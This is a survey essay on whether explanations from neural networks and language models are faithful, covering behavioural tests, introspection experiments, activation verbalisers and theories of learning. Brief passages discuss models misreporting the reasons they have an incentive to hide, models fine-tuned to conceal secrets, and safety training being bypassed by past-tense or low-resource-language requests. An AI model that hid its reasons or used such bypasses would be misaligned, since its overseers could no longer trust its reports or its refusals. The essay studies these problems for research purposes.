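| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The models chose when to use the tools, so some of the drop could have come from using them when ratings were unusually high. The neutral tool helps rule this out, although Claude and Gemini used it only about ten times each. Most of the effect came from the tool's description. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok, and Claude stopped using the tool.

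Szeider convincingly concludes that these ratings are unreliable evidence of how a task is going. It is less clear whether they are unfaithful, because the description may have changed something inside the model that the ratings then reflected accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce the pain a patient feels. Szeider leaves both possibilities open. Szeider also didn't ask the models why they had given an answer, so the experiment doesn't contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues found.

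### Do the tests suit language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, for three reasons. First, a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so if its answer changes after a tester edits the text, the edit may not be the cause. Second, even trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer. Third, a model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still label a review as positive after a tester has deleted every word that expresses an opinion.

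Better versions of the same experiments can address the first two objections. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Harmless edits can serve as controls for sensitivity to wording. The third objection partly supports the tests. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if a model's explanation is that it relied on certain words, but it gives the same answer without them, that is evidence against the explanation.

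They also want researchers to judge whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. They would still require faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, even if the explanations don't describe its reasoning. That could work for a doctor who can assess the evidence for a diagnosis, but it wouldn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the model used a patient's race. Even with the doctor, researchers would need to test whether the arguments improve decisions, because the students in Palod and colleagues' experiment found arguments persuasive without becoming better at rejecting wrong answers.

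### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also use these tests as training targets. Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two 8-billion-parameter models, rewarding an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. The correlations between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for hints about the user's preferred answer. The paper reports the same hint scores for a different kind of training, in which models only answered yes or no, so one pair may be a copying error. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions.

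The training carried over poorly to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached only 0.18 on hints. Training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. The reward also relied on a list of which insertions changed the models' answers, which the team made before training and never updated. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the answers shifting to match the list rather than from better explanations. The models also learned to write less, which reduces the risk of mentioning the wrong thing but gives readers less information.

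Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning traces that let another model predict its answers to altered questions. When a trace failed, the model rewrote it to state what had influenced the answer. On questions with planted cues, this training raised a combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms by 35 points. When the questions were changed in more general ways, prediction improved by only 2 points. Training on cues in favour of an answer also didn't carry over to cues against one. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have handled both, so much of the improvement was probably specific to the kind of cue used in training.

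The best evidence of broader learning comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who used naturally occurring behaviours their system had found to train models to say whether a particular edit would change their own response. The models also got better at judging planted hints, which the training had not targeted, and conversations from a different source. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversations. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

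A high score on a test is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the model was trained on that test. The same is true of attributions optimised for deletion and insertion curves. A fair evaluation needs to test the model on influences that its training didn't cover.

### Accurate words from an unknown source

Even a perfect score would not show how the model produced its explanation. An observer could use the statement "the output is 1 if at least one input is on" to predict the outputs of both the "either" network and its differently built variant, no matter who wrote the statement. Similarly, a language model could describe its behaviour correctly by reasoning about the question again, or by using what it learned in training about models like itself.

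Accurate predictions don't show whether a model would report a reason it had an incentive to hide. Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary questions on which the models had no clear incentive to misreport, and they note that nobody knows whether the results extend to cases where there is one. A model that explained routine decisions accurately but misreported its reasons for a few important ones would still get a good average score. To find out whether a report depends on the process it describes, researchers have to change that process inside the model and see whether the report changes too.

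## Testing whether a self-report comes from the process it describes

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to learn the calculation itself without such examples.

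The model's explanation that it carries digits would do well on many behavioural tests, because someone who believed it would correctly predict every sum the model gets right. The evidence against the explanation comes from inside the model, and is only as reliable as the graph of the model's computation. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures a fraction of that computation, so the model could do some carrying in a part nobody traced.

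A self-report is grounded if the internal process it describes caused the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. A report can be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to say so.

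We can test for grounding in the "either" network by changing its hidden unit, which is 1 when both inputs are off and 0 otherwise. Suppose we add a second output that reports whether both inputs were off. One version copies the hidden unit, and another computes the answer separately from $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both versions are right for all four inputs. If we set the hidden unit to 1 at the input (1,1), the network's main output changes from 1 to 0. The copied report also changes, but the separately computed one stays the same. Only the copied report is grounded, which we couldn't have learned from the outputs without intervening.

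### The sceptical case

A language model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state as well as on what it learned from its training data. Sceptics point out that the model produces these statements by predicting the next token, as it does any other text, but a prediction can draw on either source, so this alone doesn't settle whether a self-report comes from the process it describes. Sceptics also have to explain where an accurate report could come from if it doesn't come from that process.

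An accurate self-report may come from general knowledge. A model that says it prefers cheaper washing machines will probably be right, because most people prefer them and it learned from their writing. The model may instead work out afresh what it would answer. This could explain why Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behavior than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

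Barez and colleagues cite evidence against the opposing view, that models have privileged access to their own workings. In the study they cite, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models' temperatures. The models may have been reasoning about language models in general.

### Reporting hidden preferences

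Atkinson and colleagues ruled out general knowledge by giving a model preferences that nobody could guess. Adopting a design by Plunkett and colleagues, they trained the language model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between two washing machines. Five attributes, such as noise and price, described each option. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights $p_i$, and the right choice was the option with the higher value of

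$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value for attribute $i$ and the fraction rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The training data contained the options and the right choices but never the weights.

The researchers used 16 of the model's choices per character to infer which weights it had learned. In separate conversations, where the model could not see its earlier choices, they asked it to state how heavily it weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100, and averaged 24 of these reports.

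| Correlation | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance (inferred weights against intended weights) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Self-report accuracy (inferred weights against reported weights) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model's reports improved greatly between the two checkpoints, while its choices improved only slightly, even though nobody had trained it to report anything. It couldn't have reached the later accuracy from general knowledge, because the weights were random. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but reports from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

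They then looked for what had changed inside the model. Training had adjusted only adapters, small sets of weights added to each layer. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later checkpoint responded five or six layers earlier than the first. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough that its existing machinery for putting things into words can use it.

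An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. The model had failed to report its preferences accurately when all 40 of its layers were trainable. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more accurate. Training only the last 20 layers gave an accuracy of about zero, so the improvement didn't come merely from training fewer weights. Because the researchers controlled where the preferences were stored, this is good evidence that the location affects the reports.

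### Comparing deciding with reporting

If a report is grounded, deciding and reporting should rely on some of the same components. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters on top of the early or late checkpoint, each on one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late checkpoint reported accurately. For each adapter, they used gradients to estimate how much every component mattered to its decisions and, separately, to its reports. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

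The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for both tasks in the accurate reporters, while in the inaccurate ones it mattered most for reports and layer 49 mattered most for decisions. To check these estimates, the researchers ranked each adapter's weight matrices on one task, kept only the highest-ranked ones and ran the other task. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as accurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

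Every accurate reporter in this comparison was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints may have contributed to the result. Within the early checkpoint alone, the correlation between similarity and accuracy across 100 characters was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

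The model made no choice in the conversation where it gave its report, so even a grounded report in this experiment describes a stored preference rather than the steps of a decision. The preferences were unusually simple, with five attributes and no interactions between them. In a second model, Gemma 4 31B, an adapter that reported accurately again stored its preferences in early layers, but accurate reporting did not emerge later than good choices.

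### Injecting a concept

Another way to test grounding is to create a known internal state in a model and ask the model about it. Lindsey did this at Anthropic, in experiments first published in 2025. Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, added the vector to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

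Injecting a vector for "love" makes a model more likely to say "love", so the answer "I am thinking about love" could come from this effect alone. To say first that it has detected something, the model needs some internal signal that its state is unusual. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

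Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Success depended on the model being told about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

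In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word appeared, the model was more likely to answer that it had meant the word, and sometimes gave a made-up reason. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, but its claim to have meant the word was still false, since Lindsey had chosen it.

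### Detecting without identifying

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials and named the right concept in 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

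When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think the injected vector produces correct names by pushing the model towards the word as it writes. Correct names did appear later in the responses than wrong ones. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand also helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

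The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they look, because a model could identify some concepts and fall back on "apple" when it fails. A better test stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at layer 50 or later. Mentions didn't change significantly for layers 20 to 40, so the test doesn't show that naming depends on continued injection there. Those layers include the ones where the evidence for detection was strongest.

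*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's guesses can carry some information about a concept injected into its earlier context. The model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when given a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that affect the guess without the model recognising them as traces of an injection.

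There is also some doubt about detection itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an argument that detection is the strongest existing evidence that these reports aren't just a direct effect of the vector, because a concept's vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. But Lederman and Mahowald found that injections also made Qwen more willing to accept other strange claims. In coherent trials at one promising setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

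At the best layers, the model still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states, but lost confidence when longer prompts about the model itself reduced detection in the same way. They still tentatively conclude that the models can introspect. General knowledge can't explain the results, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. But an injected vector is an artificial disturbance, and a model that notices one may still be unable to report how it adds two numbers.

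### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about internal processes, using the results of interpretability experiments as the right answers. The questions included how an output would change after activation patching and how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. They trained both Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the original Qwen3-8B.

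| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Exactly right about patching | Exactly right about removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it. But the hint result doesn't require access to any earlier computation, because a copy of Qwen with nearly the same weights can work out what Qwen would answer with and without the hint. This explains the patching result less well, because there the model has to predict the effect of an unusual internal change. Without training, Qwen did badly on both questions, so any special access it had to its own workings was of little use until it learned to report on them.

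A further experiment suggests that being similar to a model matters more for describing its features than being the same model. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates the features of Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge compared the descriptions with existing labels on a 100-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, but the older Llama 3 8B, which has similar hidden states, scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best. Lindsey describes a related dispute. Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but Song and colleagues attributed such advantages to a model being most similar to itself.

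Training on fixed answers has another problem. It can change a model's behaviour, so an explanation that was right about the original may be wrong about the trained version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can keep up with these changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if part of the prompt were removed, using answers that described the original model throughout. The training minimised

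$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $e$ is the right explanation for question $q$, and $p$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities given by the current and original models. The first term rewards correct explanations. The second penalises changes in the response $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

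The model's behaviour still changed a little during training. Where the original and trained models called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour rather than the original's 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of users' stories, and 63% for refusals of requests. If the model had only memorised its training answers, its explanations would have matched the original model's behaviour instead. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model without the penalty on changed behaviour. Explanations also matched the model's new behaviour after larger changes, which the researchers produced by training it on other tasks at the same time.

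Guo and colleagues tested whether explaining and behaving shared a mechanism by patching hidden states at many places and measuring the effect on both. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected, because the question about the model's behaviour contained the original prompt, and changing how a model represents a prompt will affect almost anything it says about that prompt. But the gap between the two models suggests that training with the penalty made the explanation depend more on the computation behind the behaviour.

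These results are evidence against the claim that trained explanations are only imitation. They don't show that an explanation uses information kept from when the model reached its answer, because the model could be working out from scratch what it would do. None of these experiments shows a model correctly describing the steps of an ordinary computation, which Claude failed to do on the addition problem.

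### Translating hidden states into words

A different approach gives a model's hidden states to a verbaliser, a second language model that describes them in words and may be a copy of the first. The verbaliser may be reconstructing the input text and answering from its own knowledge, so its descriptions can look like reports of what the first model was thinking even when they are not.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using questions from earlier evaluations, such as what currency a country uses. They compared two methods, LIT and Patchscopes, with a model that saw the original text but no hidden states. LIT trains its verbaliser to answer questions about hidden states, while Patchscopes usually needs no training.

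| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no hidden states | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than the model that saw only the text. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states. Answering the questions from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the six kinds of question. When the verbaliser had learned facts that the first model hadn't, its answers often drew on those facts. These results show that the usual questions were a poor test, but they don't show that hidden states contain no information beyond the text.

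A fair test needs information that the first model has and the text lacks. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained verbalisers to answer questions about hidden states and evaluated them on tasks of this kind. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading hidden states can beat reading the transcript only when the model has secrets added by fine-tuning (further training). The verbalisers from *Activation Oracles* recovered some of these secrets.

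*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) directly answers the objection about reconstructed text. It used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of one model, each with a different secret, received the same text, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model gave three different answers. The text can't explain the differences, so the verbaliser must have used something that fine-tuning had changed in the hidden states.

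Verbalisers are still unreliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing ones give fabricated and vague answers, and that better training improved their abilities only marginally. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a verbaliser's answer can omit a concept that a linear probe reads from the same hidden state, so an omission isn't evidence that the concept is absent. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

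## Whether explanations need a theory of learning

Researchers usually probe a network, patch it or ask for its reasons after it has finished training. Some critics think this work needs a theory of learning, meaning an account of why training on certain data produces a network with a certain behaviour and structure. Their complaint combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that scientists can't use networks to understand the world until they know why networks generalise, or do well on inputs outside the training data. The second is that nobody can understand a part of a network without knowing how training produced it. The third is that only a theory of learning can justify the units and assumptions that explanation methods start from.

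### Understanding the world with a network

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a network whose workings they don't understand. In her view, they are limited instead by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it uses as long as the answers are right. Sullivan thinks the inner workings of a network matter just as little, provided that people know how it was trained and tested and have some idea of what it responds to, for instance from saliency maps. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can teach doctors something because they already have evidence that the look of a mole is linked to the disease.

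The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree. A routine for factorials calculates a function that people already know in full, because one line defines it, but nobody has such a definition for "picture of a 7". The MNIST collection gives the right answers for 70,000 handwritten digits, but there are about $10^{236}$ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, even if every pixel is either black or white. Although the network's parameters specify its function exactly, that function is far too complicated to reason with. Sullivan's comparison works for the "both" network, which anyone can use after hearing that its output is 1 only when both inputs are on, but an image classifier has no such summary.

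Räz and Beisbart also doubt that saliency maps can fill the gap. A gradient map describes how the output responds to small changes to one image, so learning how the network behaves in general would take a huge number of maps. Some popular kinds of map also fail the tests that Adebayo and colleagues devised.

Their main objection is that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, but because the hospital gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have put them in danger.

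### The shuffled-label experiment

Räz and Beisbart use an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 to show how little anyone understands about why networks predict well. The team shuffled the labels in standard image collections, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Ordinary networks still learned the training images' new labels. They could only do so by memorising, since the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Yet the same kinds of network did well on new images after training on the correct labels.

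This is a problem for the classical explanation of generalisation, which is that a model does well on new data if it is too limited to memorise its training data. For a problem with two classes, one standard result holds with high probability:

$$\text{error on new inputs} \;\leq\; \text{training error} + R + \varepsilon_n.$$

The term $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The Rademacher complexity $R$ measures how well models of this kind can match random labels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If networks can memorise any labels, $R$ is close to 1, and the formula guarantees only that the error is at most about 100%, whether the network has learned to recognise dogs or has memorised noise.

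So the explanation must involve the data and how training searches for a solution, not only what the network can represent. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes useful progress since then but finds that existing theory often can't predict when a network will generalise or remain reliable.

Räz and Beisbart hope for proofs that a network's error stays low even in the worst case, which would make it unlikely that the network relies on a misleading correlation. The pneumonia example suggests a limit to this hope. Asthma was correlated with survival in that hospital, so a model that used it could be accurate for any number of new patients who received the same care. A proof of low error on such patients would not reveal the danger. The researchers discovered it because one of their models consisted of readable rules and doctors could explain the odd rule.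 They decided not to use their neural network, although it was more accurate, because they couldn't check it for similar mistakes.

Sullivan could reply that this is link uncertainty, because the problem is how the model relates to patients. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, is a way of understanding the network itself. Both descriptions seem right, which supports Räz and Beisbart's further point that the two kinds of ignorance can't be cleanly separated.

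### What counts as understanding

According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), a network's prediction can help scientists understand why something happened only if the network contains a correct explanation. The scientists must also know what that explanation is, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it.

Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to forecast the weather using almost no knowledge of meteorology, and together these did only slightly less well than a leading European model. Conventional weather models contain equations for the motion of fluids, which help explain why a storm forms. Without further study, the most anyone could say from the networks is that later weather depends on earlier weather in the way they calculate. More evidence for that statement would reduce link uncertainty but wouldn't make it an explanation.

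Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into a network's design, trained it on the movements of the planets, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out".

Sullivan is right in a weaker sense, because a model can help people grasp how things are connected, which philosophers call objectual understanding, without giving them an explanation. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest on climate records and found that it reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when they included human influence on the climate. This is evidence that human activity contributed to the warming, as long as the model tracks the relationship correctly and leaves out no other cause. Beisbart accepts that this kind of reasoning doesn't require detailed knowledge of the model's internals.

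Even the stronger kind of understanding doesn't seem to require a general theory of why networks generalise. Beisbart's conditions concern a particular network and what it contains. He and Räz allow that someone might work out why one network performs well without knowing why networks in general do. The claim that scientists must wait for such a theory is therefore too strong, though they need to know more about a network than its accuracy.

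### Whether a part makes sense without its history

In an essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra cites the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and applies it to neural networks, with training in place of evolution. Saphra's example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once thought the nesting bird was honoured to feed its guest, and Saphra argues that without the theory of evolution it would have been hard to see that the bird was being tricked.

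The cuckoo example is weaker than it looks, because in 1788 Edward Jenner described the young cuckoo pushing its nest-mates out, some seventy years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Watching the nest was enough to show that the hosts lost their chicks, though explaining why they go on feeding the cuckoo took the theory of evolution.

Saphra's examples from language models are more persuasive. Words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammar often have similar hidden states. This may be because the model represents grammar, or only because words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar phrases. This is useful evidence, but researchers could also test the finished model on nonsense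 sentences, whose grammatically linked words rarely occur together elsewhere.

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and warns that interventions on a finished model can mislead. If shutting off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may produce French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts of the model. That is a good reason to intervene more carefully and measure the side effects, but it doesn't show that the answer lies in the neuron's history.

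Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, argue more broadly that an account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, while an account of a finished model covers only one set of weights. They propose three signs of progress, in order of increasing difficulty: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. Work on memorisation has made a start on prediction by showing that checkpoints from partway through a training run are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages the final model will memorise.

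Some engineers say that steady improvement is enough, but Biderman and colleagues reply that without theory nobody can anticipate failures or rely on success at one scale to continue at the next. Others think that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory. Biderman and colleagues point out that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to deal successfully with random processes. They also don't think automated research would remove the need for theory, because a research process that nobody understands would produce better models without making their failures more predictable.

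The remaining objection is that companies have to reduce harm now, with whatever fixes they have. Biderman and colleagues accept such fixes but consider them fragile. Safety training can fail, for example, when a user puts a forbidden request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

These are good reasons to study training, but they don't show that a finished structure can't be understood without its history. The "both" network was never trained; its two weights of 1 and its bias of −1 were chosen by hand. Its formula still explains everything it does. If training had produced the same three numbers, the formula would explain that network equally well.

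The training history would instead explain why the network has these numbers and not others. If the training data contained only (0,0) and (1,1), the "either" network would have fitted them just as well, and only an account of training could explain why one network emerged rather than the other. In real networks, researchers had to look at early training to learn why class-selective neurons exist.

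Saphra concedes that simple claims about what a part does can be made without studying training, just as ancient people knew what eyes were for without knowing how they evolved. Some harder claims can be too. In 1628, William Harvey used dissection, experiment and arithmetic to show that the heart drives blood around the body, more than two centuries before anyone could explain how hearts evolved. This helps researchers, because companies rarely release training checkpoints of their models, and access to several training runs of a large model is even rarer.

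### Assumptions built into the methods

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a network before they can describe its parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation is theory-laden, meaning that it rests on assumptions that do not come from the data. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, for example, assume in advance that features are directions in the hidden state and that few of them are active at once, even though the features may seem to emerge by themselves. Some designs also assume that a weakly active feature is rarely important.

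For example, suppose a layer only copies $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that its hidden states are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A dictionary with one direction for each input reconstructs all four states perfectly, but needs two active features for (1,1). If (1,1) is added as a third direction, that state needs only one. A method that minimises the number of active features will therefore select the larger dictionary, which includes a "both" feature even though the layer only copies its inputs. Reconstruction quality can't reveal this problem, because both dictionaries reconstruct the states perfectly.

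No method can reliably separate unlabelled data into its true components without assuming something about the data's structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have, which a theory of networks alone could not supply.

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy particular components, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that networks build complex computations from simpler ones. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think that the mathematics of training could give these assumptions better support. They call the theory they foresee "learning mechanics", and compare it to physics and the study of circuits and features to biology. Such a theory might establish when training leads to each of the assumed properties.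 This is still a hope, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among their open problems.

### Results a theory has already given

Some pieces of the theory exist. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues worked out how deep linear networks learn. These have several layers but no ReLUs or other nonlinear steps. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and has to learn a pattern of strength $s$, so training reduces the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$. If the weights start out equal and training proceeds in very small steps, the product $u = ab$ changes at the rate

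$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

Learning is slow while $u$ is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as $u$ approaches $s$. The network learns stronger patterns sooner. Suppose two separate patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and $u$ starts at 0.001 for each. At time 2.5 the network has learned 92% of the stronger pattern and 13% of the weaker one. Someone who examined the network then would correctly find that it makes little use of the weaker pattern. The equation explains why and predicts that the finding won't last, because by time 5 the network will have learned 96% of the weaker pattern. Ordinary networks are not this simple, but Simon and colleagues report that they often learn simple functions before complicated ones in a similar way.

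Another result saves engineers expensive trial and error. The learning rate determines how far the parameters move at each training step, and with the usual settings its best value falls as a network gets wider, meaning that its layers have more units. Yang and colleagues wrote the rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^c$$

and worked out how this rate and the initial weights should scale if very wide networks are to keep changing their hidden states during training. With their scaling, the best $\eta_0$ stays nearly constant as width grows. Engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

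The underlying mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully account for the method's success at ordinary widths. It also doesn't describe what any hidden unit represents. Simon and colleagues expect that even a mature learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Researchers therefore can't use today's theory to determine whether a particular autoencoder has found the right features. Direct tests, such as editing a feature and checking whether the predicted effect occurs, provide better evidence.

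### Tested explanations without a theory

Medicine is the usual example of a field that gets reliable results without fully explaining why its treatments work. Nguyen notes that nobody calls medicine alchemy for this reason, though critics have called deep learning that. Biderman and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from medicine before germ theory, when doctors refined their treatments without knowing what caused disease.

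The history of medicine supports both sides. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands after dissecting corpses, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Semmelweis blamed particles from the corpses and knew nothing of bacteria. Doctors had bled patients since antiquity, but when Pierre Louis counted outcomes in the 1830s, he found that bloodletting did little for pneumonia. In both cases, counting patients showed whether the treatment worked, without any theory of germs. But germ theory led Joseph Lister to apply antiseptics to surgical wounds in the 1860s, which the maternity clinic's figures alone could not have justified.

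Similarly, the Wright brothers flew using tables of lift and drag that they had measured in a wind tunnel. Modern aerodynamics, which Biderman and colleagues credit with turning flight into predictable engineering, came later.

Networks may be harder to study in this way than bodies or wings. Nguyen observes that a biologist can usually assign a question to a level, such as molecules or cells. With a network, researchers often don't know whether to look for the answer in single neurons, whole layers, the training data or the training procedure. This makes a good explanation harder to find, but researchers can still test one they have.

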